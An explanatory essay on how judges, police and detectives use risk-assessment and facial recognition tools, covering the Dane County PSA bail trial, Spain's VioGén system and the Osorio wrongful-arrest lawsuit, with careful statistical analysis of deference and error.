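The people suing Workday may never get the data to show how its AI changed employers' decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could measure how a risk score changed a judge's decisions, because for two and a half years the county provided the score in only half of its bail hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first known randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges in real criminal cases.

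### Signature bonds and cash bail

People in Dane County's jail go before a judge, officially called a court commissioner, within about two days of their arrest. The judge mainly chooses between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, the person signs a promise to return to court and owes money only if they break the bond's terms, and even then the county rarely collects. With cash bail, the person must deposit money before release. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money for a fee. Nobody uses the state's procedure for refusing bail altogether because it is too burdensome, so a judge who wants to keep someone in jail sets cash bail that the person probably can't pay.

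Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that each hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people heard in an afternoon. Even so, the judge had usually read the charges and a police officer's sworn account beforehand. The judge also heard a prosecutor and a public defender, could look up the person's criminal record, and was free to choose either bond. The person could then ask another judge to review the bail. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, had no comparable process.

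### Nine factors, three scores and a recommendation

If the case number was even, the judge and both lawyers also received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development.

The PSA uses nine factors. One is age, and the other eight come from the current charge and the person's criminal history. They include previous convictions, whether another case was pending, and court dates the person missed in the past two years or earlier. Race and gender are not among them. The tool gives each factor a weight, which its designers calculated from past cases, and produces three scores:

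- the risk of missing a court date, from 1 to 6
- the risk of a new arrest or citation before the case ends, from 1 to 6
- a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of a new violent offence.

Every jurisdiction calculates the scores the same way, but each has its own rule, called the Decision Making Framework, for turning them into a recommendation, which the judge doesn't have to follow. Dane County's rule recommended either a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail, as well as how closely to supervise the person after release. Two counties could give the same person identical scores but different recommendations because one tolerates more risk than the other.

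### How often the judge and the tool disagreed

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, counting only each person's first arrest. They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Judge without printout | Judge with printout |
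|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 284 of 943 cases (195 + 89), or 30.1%, without the printout, and in 232 of 948 (162 + 70), or 24.5%, with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

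The judge's decision agreed with the tool's recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge had seen the printout, and about 70% of the time when the judge hadn't. The 75% alone could therefore make the tool seem more influential than it was. If we assume that the printout never pushed the judge away from the recommendation, it changed about six decisions in every 100. Without the printout, the judge would have disagreed with the tool in about 30 of every 100 cases, so the judge still disagreed in about four-fifths of those cases after seeing it.

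The tool's printout made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These changes almost cancelled out, so the judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way. Comparing only the overall rates would have suggested that the printout had no influence.

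### How to assess a decision when the outcome is unknown

The researchers also examined whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. They counted it as a mistake to grant a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, or to impose cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

Unnecessary detentions are hard to count. A person who can't pay bail may wait for trial in jail, so nobody finds out what they would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who jails everyone who seems slightly risky will look very accurate if we check only the people who were released.

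Judges may have jailed people because of something that isn't in the scores, such as a threat the police described. It may therefore be wrong to assume that those people would have behaved like people with the same scores who went free.

Randomisation offers a better solution, though it reveals only the difference between the two groups, not the number of mistakes in either. The table uses the outcomes that Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported for new arrests and citations. (Ben-Michael and colleagues later used a slightly updated version of the data.)

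| | Judge without printout | Judge with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest or citation | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest or citation | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, conduct on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Because the case number determined who got a printout, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share was 72 in every 100. Without the printout, the judge gave 52.4 of those 72 a signature bond, and the other 19.6 got cash bail unnecessarily. With the printout, 53.1 got a signature bond and 18.9 got unnecessary cash bail. The difference is 0.7 people in every 100, and it would be the same if the true share were 65% or 75%.

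The first kind of mistake also fell, from 22.4 to 21.3 per 100. On these raw counts, the printout prevented about 1.7 mistakes in every 100 cases. But the standard error is roughly 3.7, so the printout could easily have had no effect or even done some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases and found no significant improvement for new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates. They also did not find that the judge reliably chose the right recommendations to override.

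### How the tool would have done alone

The tool didn't decide any of the cases by itself, but the researchers could estimate a range for how well it would have done. In 195 of the cases without a printout, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, so we know how those people behaved. In another 89, the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, so we have to consider how those people might have behaved on a signature bond. The tool's true error rate must lie between the rate if all 89 would have got into trouble and the rate if none would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more precise version of this method.

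They found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white people. It was not significantly better than the judge at avoiding the opposite mistake. Its overall error rate for new violent crimes was also significantly higher than the judge's.

The county's strict rule explains part of this result. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but only about 5% of people were arrested for a new violent crime. Even if the tool had identified all of them, about 31 in every 100 people would have got cash bail unnecessarily. The judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases and could have kept this number to about 20. A county could reduce these mistakes by making its rule more lenient, without changing the scores.

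Strictness may also be justified if failing to prevent a crime is much worse than jailing someone unnecessarily. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different weights for the two mistakes. For new violent crimes, the judge did better than the tool if unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who went on to commit one. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds the result was unclear. The tool was never clearly better, even when one mistake counted 100 times as much as the other.

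The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide. It was harsher than the judge too, though it is far weaker than current models.

### What the full trial found

These analyses cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present theirs as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, covers the whole trial and reaches a similar conclusion. The printout caused modest changes in decisions. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But the printout had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. People were newly arrested or cited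 in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the tool didn't distinguish risks well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference, as they estimate that only about 5% of people would get into trouble on a signature bond but not with cash bail.

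If that estimate is right, the trial was very unlikely to detect an effect on crime. The printout changed about 6% of decisions in the first-year data. If bail affects the behaviour of one person in 20, those changes would make a difference in about three cases per 1,000, preventing trouble in some and causing it in others. The trial therefore shows that the printout didn't make the county noticeably safer, but a better tool might not have done so either.

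### A trial of mostly one judge

The trial covered thousands of hearings but very few judges. Greiner and colleagues report that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) says that only one judge took part, which slightly overstates what Greiner and colleagues report. Still, the results mostly describe how one person used the tool, and a judge with less experience or confidence might have followed it much more often.

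Hanson used only part of the printout, as advice to inform his own decision. He began with the score for missing court and the record behind it, then checked for pending cases and looked at the score for new crime. He mostly ignored the violence flag, which he thought too crude, and he suspected that the recommendation reflected a debate about community standards rather than evidence.

But Hanson was wrong about how much the PSA helped. He called it "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. Before there were any results to share, a researcher asked what he would say if it had no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, and he said he would be astonished. The county was also confident enough not to wait for the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the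 assessment for every eligible person in custody from January 2020.

The trial may have underestimated the tool's influence. Hanson said he became better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the tool influenced both groups of cases, and the difference between them would understate its effect. Raji and Liu argue that, to keep decisions consistent, a judge who sees scores in only half of cases may also give them less weight than one who sees them every time.

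### Judges in other places

Results from Utah suggest that Hanson's response wasn't unusual. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. The judges made the first decision about release from paper files alone, and were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% of all cases with it, they imposed cash bail when the tool recommended release. In about 5% of cases in each group, they released someone against the recommendation.

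Counting both kinds of disagreement, the judges disagreed with the tool in about 58% of cases when they didn't see its output and 52% when they did. That six-point drop is almost the same as in Dane County, although the tool there was usually harsher than the judges. In both places, the tool changed a few decisions but left most disagreements in place.

It is harder to say whether the Utah judges' decisions improved. Imai and colleagues show that the answer depends on how bad one considers unnecessary bail to be. The worse one considers it, the better the decisions made with the PSA look, because they were more lenient. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what someone will do if released but not whether bail would change that, which a judge also needs to know.

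Judges differ in how well they override risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts, including a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to be good at picking out useful information from the case reports, and were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. Human review can therefore lower accuracy with some judges but not others, and an average across judges would hide this difference.

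Overrides can also introduce bias. Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing in 2003, and Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges often departed from its advice. These departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. But according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. The same paper reports that judges in Kentucky rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities.

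The tool's influence in Virginia fell over time, which is some evidence against the worry that judges will gradually stop thinking for themselves, though it comes from one state and one tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. Most of the research comes from the United States and concerns a handful of tools. It is also weak evidence about other professions. Spanish police officers, for example, rarely change the risk scores they receive in domestic violence cases. Judges may defer less because a bail hearing usually has a lawyer on each side, so someone will often argue against the recommendation.

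The PSA performed poorly in Dane County, but the research does not show that judges will always do better than software. The same review describes a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more sophisticated algorithm on bail decisions. They found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, though these figures come from simulations rather than a court.

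### What an appeal court can check

Judges also use risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis appealed his Wisconsin sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its formula secret. He argued that the secrecy prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence and ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any report containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that studies have raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders.

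The ruling, like most defences of these tools, depends on the judge's discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined ten policy documents about controversial risk scores in the United States, and all ten emphasised human discretion. The evidence from Dane County suggests that judges can exercise this discretion in practice, but an appeal court has to decide whether a judge did so in a particular case.

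Suppose two judges see the same high score and impose the same five-year sentence. Before seeing the score, one had settled on five years and the other had been thinking of three. Both can honestly cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's long criminal record, because those reasons would support either sentence. The record probably also helped to produce the high score. An appeal court cannot tell from their reasons which judge had been thinking of three years.

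The court could ask the judge whether the score affected the decision. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may well be true, but a judge who has seen a score can't go back and decide without it. Hanson was sincere and experienced, and he still misjudged how the PSA affected his decisions.

The meaning of "determinative" is unclear. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending cases who had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. Asmus, the official presiding, called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Other considerations had made the decision close, but the assessment seems to have settled it, and without it the man might have had to pay $300. If "determinative" means that the judge considered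 nothing else, almost no score will ever be determinative. The word could also mean that the decision would have been different without the score, which can be true in any close case.

A randomised trial can show how often a score makes a difference, but not in which cases. Among people in Dane County with a score of 5 for new crime, the printout reduced signature bonds by 13 in every 100 cases. At least 13 in every 100 of these people therefore got cash bail because the judge saw the printout, but nobody can identify them. Each of their files would contain a police account and a criminal record that could justify the decision without any score. To know whether a score changed one person's sentence, an appeal court would need a record of what the judge had decided before seeing the score, and *Loomis* doesn't require judges to keep one.

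## Spanish police and the risk score for domestic violence

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported a partner or former partner is to suffer violence from him again. Spain's interior ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. Officers reportedly keep its risk score about 95% of the time, whereas the judge in Dane County departed from the recommendation of the tool used there in about a quarter of cases after seeing it.

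### From questionnaire to police protection

An officer interviews the woman, checks her account against police records and witnesses where possible, and answers 35 questions on a form. The questions include whether the man used a weapon, whether his aggression has increased in the last six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) explains that a formula gives more weight to the answers that research has linked most closely to repeat violence. The psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to disclose the formula. Since 2019 a second calculation has estimated the risk of a lethal attack, which can automatically raise the result.

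The result is a risk level, and the police must take certain measures at each level. The table lists the main measures from the current protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), and the number of active cases on 31 October 2025 from Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

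| Level | Active cases | Main compulsory protection | Regular review within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Advice, a 24-hour police number, and calls or visits | 90 days (60 if a court order is in force) |
| Medium | 14,753 | Occasional patrols near her home, work and children's school | 30 days |
| High | 988 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for a tracking device | 7 days |
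| Extreme | 23 | Constant police protection for her and intensive monitoring of him | 72 hours |

Until 2025 there was a fifth level, "negligible", below low.

### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

Officially, the officer makes the final decision. But under the protocol, officers can only raise the risk level the system gives, if they have seen signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. They can't lower it, though it may fall at a later review. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch also mentioned only a power to raise the score, so the limit probably predates the current protocol.

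This rule is sensible if the worst mistake is to leave a woman in danger without protection. But an officer guarding someone who doesn't need it isn't available to guard someone who does. The rule also means that the 95% acceptance rate can understate how often officers disagree with the software. Suppose an officer handles 100 cases and thinks the risk level is too low in five and too high in another five. The officer can change only the first five, so the records show 95% acceptance even though the officer disagreed with the software in 10% of cases.

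### Where the 95% figure comes from

A 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, attributes the figure to officials. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* trace it to a 2014 study, which Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) identifies as the work of Zurita Bayona. Eticas, which studies the social effects of technology, cited the figure but didn't measure it, yet the legal scholar Sanz Gallardo (2026) credits it to Eticas in *AI that suggests solutions*. Unless the officials had newer data, all these sources rely on one measurement, made before the 2019 changes to the form and the 2025 overhaul.

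Even if the figure is still correct, it could result from attentive officers using a good tool or inattentive officers using a bad one. Officers also supply the answers behind the score. An officer who believes that a man is dangerously jealous will record this on the form, so the score may already reflect the officer's judgement. To measure how much the software changes officers' minds, researchers would need to know what risk level the officers would have chosen without it. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has done the studies to show how the police or courts use VioGén.

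### What 98 killings can and cannot show

The New York Times also examined reports from a Spanish judicial agency that gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. In total, 247 women had been killed after an assessment since 2007, but the ministry declined to release their risk levels, so Sanz Gallardo's figure of 55 of 247 uses the wrong total.

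Of the 98 victims, 55 had scores at the two lowest risk levels. That is alarming, but about 83% of active cases in 2024 had scores that low. If the score had nothing to do with the risk of being killed, we would expect about 81 of the victims to come from those levels. On these figures, a woman at a higher level was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman at the two lowest.

This comparison is rough because levels fall over time, so the share of women who start at a low level is probably smaller than 83%. For example, only 23 women in the whole country were at extreme risk on the day of the ministry's count, although a police chief in Malaga told the BBC that VioGén puts nine or ten women at that level every month. But as long as more than 56% of women started at the two lowest levels, women at those levels were still killed at a lower rate than women at higher levels. Police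 protection may also have saved some women at the higher levels, which would make the score look less accurate than it was.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also says that killings are too rare to predict accurately. About three in every 10,000 of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed. Applying the rough fourfold difference gives about two in 10,000 at the lowest levels and eight in 10,000 at the higher ones. Even at the higher levels, the police would have to protect more than 1,000 women to reach one whose partner would otherwise kill her.

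A sample of deaths can't give an overall error rate, because it leaves out everyone who survived. The ministry's figures on renewed abuse are more useful, and they show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. If those rates applied to the roughly 76,000 women at these levels in 2024, between 6,000 and 11,000 would report being harmed again. "Low" therefore means lower than for other women who have gone to the police, and an officer or judge would be mistaken to read it as "safe". The true rates may be higher, since many women don't report abuse.

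### The case for VioGén

VioGén's defenders say we should judge it by how well it predicts new assaults, which are much more common than killings. In a 2017 study, the ministry's own team measured this with the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen woman whose partner attacked her again had a higher score than one whose partner didn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén scored between 0.658 and 0.8, so it is clearly better than chance but would still rank many pairs of women in the wrong order.

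Investigations before VioGén were also far from perfect. They depended on the experience of whichever officer was on duty, according to Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the programme. A standard form helps a young officer who meets a victim late at night ask about warning signs they might not have thought of. It also helps the police set priorities. A commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that his staff couldn't possibly protect every victim.

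According to the government, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may account for part of this fall, but Spain also introduced other measures under a 2004 law on violence against women, and there is no comparison group. In 2018, the ministry turned down Eticas' offer of a free, confidential audit. Eticas did an external audit instead, which the ministry dismisses because Eticas didn't have VioGén's data, which only the ministry could have provided.

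### Two human checks on one score

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old who lived near Seville, told the police that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. He had also thrown a kitchen ladle that hit their three-year-old child. The police interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk of further abuse as negligible.

The next day she went to court with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

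Either the police or the judge could have prevented the score from determining how much protection she got. The police could have raised it, and the judge could have granted the order regardless. But the judge treated the score as evidence, so the judge's check partly depended on the police's.

Suppose VioGén wrongly rates 100 women at low risk, and the police notice half of the mistakes, which leaves 50. If a judge assesses the danger independently and notices half of those, 25 women remain unprotected. If the score reassures the judge, who then notices only one in ten, 45 remain unprotected, although their cases have also had two human reviews. A judge may even trust the score more because a police officer approved it, without knowing whether the officer considered it carefully.

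In another case, in 2018, a judge in Castellón let a man keep seeing his two daughters, partly because VioGén had rated the risk to their mother, Itziar P., as low. Seven months later he killed both girls.

Judges don't have to follow the score and, unlike the police, can depart from it in either direction. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Malaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger to women rated at medium or high risk. Judges receive the answers on the form, so they can look for mistakes, but they can't see how the formula weighs each answer. The police manual *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020) warns that the assessment never proves the reported facts.

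An independent judge may not be enough to offset a low score. Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022, and VioGén rated her at low risk. A court granted her a restraining order a few days later, but friends and family said that he largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police wouldn't act because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating. The court had departed from the score, but the score apparently still limited what the police did.

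In 2020 Escarraman's family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her. Holding the state responsible makes sense when an officer, a judge and software have all contributed to a mistake, and it avoids scapegoating the officer who filled in the form. But the ruling came four years after her death, and it doesn't show which of the two checks failed.

### VioGén 2 and the death of Lina

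In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul called VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officers would have to enter more information and that agencies would be able to share it more easily. The new protocol, which took effect on 30 June, requires the police to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and to agree a personal safety plan with her. The software doesn't learn from new cases or adjust its own thresholds.

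The overhaul also abolished the "negligible" level, which removes a misleading label but doesn't by itself give anyone more protection. About 85% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in November 2024, and about the same share were at the new low level in October 2025.

While the old system was still in use, a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena, near Malaga, because her former partner had threatened her. VioGén rated her at medium risk, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, on 9 February 2025, she died in a fire at her home. The police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key.

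It isn't known whether the score influenced the judge in Lina's case. It did affect how soon the police had to contact her again, which was within 30 days at medium risk and within a week at high risk. VioGén 2 requires a first review within 15 days for anyone at medium risk or above. Under that rule, the police would have had to reassess Lina before the day she died, though they might still have missed the danger.

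In October 2026 the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of the algorithm because only 1% of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That percentage alone doesn't show that the ratings are too low, since we don't know how many women should be at those levels. In November Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical faults in both versions of VioGén (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*).

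On 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new assessment that will cover digital harassment and economic control, as RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports. According to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026), the ministry developed the new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, but the next government will have to introduce them.

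### Why police might follow a score more than judges do

We can't simply compare the 95% in Spain with the roughly 75% in Dane County, where the judge could depart from the recommendation in either direction. Still, police might defer more for several reasons.

There is good evidence that many officers are overworked. A police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Experiments described earlier found that people under time pressure can rely more on a system's advice, but no study has tested this with VioGén. Escarraman's five-hour interview shows that a long conversation doesn't guarantee a better result.

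Training is a problem too. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, which polices rural Spain, had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. Officers without specialist training may miss signs of danger and be less confident about overruling the software, but again nobody has measured whether this affects how often they raise the score.

Under the protocol, resources depend on the score. An officer who raises a case to extreme risk commits colleagues to guarding the woman day and night, whereas a judge who grants a restraining order doesn't have to find the staff to enforce it. Sanz Gallardo argues that the link between score and resources, along with workload and anchoring, turns the recommendation into a decision in practice. The argument is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence that officers leave scores unchanged to save resources.

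The weakest explanation is that officers fear being blamed for departing from the score. Fear of blame could lead them to accept a low score, because they can blame the software if the woman is attacked, but it could also lead them to raise the score, because they are unlikely to be blamed for being too careful. None of the evidence from Spain shows which effect is stronger.

A woman at a police station may have nobody to argue that her risk score is too low. Luz, from a village in southern Spain, told the New York Times that she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, partly because she knew some of them. VioGén repeatedly rated her at low risk. Her rating rose to extreme, and she received round-the-clock protection, only after she began working with a lawyer who specialised in gender violence.

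## A detective sued for an arrest based on a facial recognition match

Stefany González Escarraman's family won its case against the Spanish state rather than the officer who filled in the form, but in Kentucky Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department. Osorio says Kilmer got him jailed for attempted cheque fraud only because facial recognition software had linked him to a picture of the suspect. In early November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the case could go ahead.

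### From a bank camera to a jail

Uniting Now's *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (2026) describes how the case began. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at Heritage Bank in Florence, using a Texas driving licence that was probably fake too. The teller refused and the man left. Kilmer took a still from the bank's security camera and ran it through facial recognition software. The software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile.

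Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Osorio, and the lawsuit doesn't give his reason for choosing Osorio over the other man. He obtained a warrant, and Osorio went to jail. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, while another account puts it in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

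Osorio alleges in his complaint that he and the man in the bank's picture had different haircuts, head shapes and facial features, and shared little beyond being Black men with facial hair. He also alleges that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet heard evidence on either allegation.

### How a search finds lookalikes

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. To identify a suspect, the software compares the list for the suspect's picture with the list for every photograph in a database. It then ranks the photographs by similarity and returns the closest, usually only those above a set threshold.

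Suppose the database holds photographs of 10 million people, and one stranger in a million resembles the suspect closely enough to pass the threshold. The search will return about ten innocent people. If the suspect is in the database, he is probably on the list too. If he isn't, everyone on the list is innocent, including the top match.

A stricter threshold would return fewer innocent people but miss more culprits. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares this choice with medical testing, where a test for an infectious disease may be set to give more false alarms so that it misses fewer contagious patients. That works because a clinician then examines the patient. A police force that sets a low threshold likewise depends on a detective to rule out the false matches.

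The detective is poorly placed to check the match by comparing the faces. Suppose a detective says "same man" for 95% of genuine matches and for 1% of strangers chosen at random. If a randomly chosen man had an even chance of being the culprit, a "yes" would raise that chance to 99%. But the software returns strangers who look like the culprit, and the detective might say "same man" for about 60% of them. A "yes" would then raise an even chance to only 61%, because the detective is largely repeating the comparison the software has already made.

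A visual comparison is more useful for ruling someone out. In an earlier Louisiana case (Fortune, 2023), Randal Quran Reid's lawyer showed the sheriff's office photographs and videos of him. According to Reid's lawsuit, the man in the surveillance footage was considerably heavier and didn't have Reid's mole. The sheriff's office asked a judge to withdraw the warrant, and Reid went free six days after his arrest. If Osorio looked as different from the suspect as he says, a careful comparison could have cleared him too.

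The search result itself also gave Kilmer reason to doubt it. The software had linked one face to two different men, so at least one match had to be wrong.

### What the judge decided

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge may issue an arrest warrant only if a sworn statement shows probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The Supreme Court has declined to express this standard as a percentage. In theory the same standard covers searches and arrests, but Abelson (2025), in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, argues that the Court implicitly considers how much the police intrude on someone's privacy or liberty. If so, evidence that justifies looking at someone's bank records may not justify putting them in jail.

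According to ID Tech, Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to think that Kilmer wouldn't have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

Police can often arrest someone because one eyewitness recognised them, and good software probably recognises faces in clear photographs better than most eyewitnesses do. But an eyewitness saw the crime and can answer questions about the light, the distance and how sure they are. We also can't tell from the software's accuracy how likely a particular match is to be right. Suppose the software finds the culprit in 99% of searches when his photograph is in the database, and returns a stranger in 20% of searches when it isn't. If half of all culprits are in the database, 100 searches will produce about 50 correct matches and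 ten wrong ones, so one match in six will be wrong.

The rule also has a justification that doesn't depend on error rates. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that probable cause is about making the police account for their decisions, not about statistics. An officer has to explain why the facts suggest that this person did it, and a judge has to be able to examine the explanation. If the officer says only that the software returned Osorio's photograph, the judge learns what led the officer to him but has almost nothing to examine. On this view, even an extremely accurate program couldn't replace the officer's reasons.

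Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio hadn't shown such a violation. American courts have long held that an anonymous tip needs corroboration before it can justify an arrest. A face match resembles a tip from someone the police can't question, so the principle is relevant even though an officer could say that the technology is too new for earlier cases to have covered it. Meredith held that Kilmer doesn't have immunity at this stage.

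This was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, as in the UnitedHealth case. Meredith didn't find that Kilmer relied on the match alone, or that Kilmer owes Osorio anything. Kilmer can raise immunity again, and he could still win if the evidence shows that he had other grounds for suspicion. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The ruling also concerns who committed a crime that had definitely happened. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that uses AI to scan number-plate camera records and flag vehicles whose routes look "suspicious", so that officers can pull them over. A driver flagged for an odd route has no particular accusation to disprove, whereas Osorio could prove he wasn't at the bank.

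### Why "lead only" was not enough

According to the complaint, the Florence Police Department's policy already treated a match as an investigative lead that couldn't establish a suspect's identity by itself. If Kilmer acted as Osorio alleges, he broke that policy without being stopped.

Such warnings have failed elsewhere. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The search report that led to him stated in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for arrest. In Ohio, a detective investigating a killing used a match from the company Clearview AI to get a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert*, a case summary by an association of American defence lawyers, notes that Clearview's disclaimers describe its results as leads only. According to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert*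 (2026), the detective had received this warning and then removed every mention of the technology from his sworn statement.

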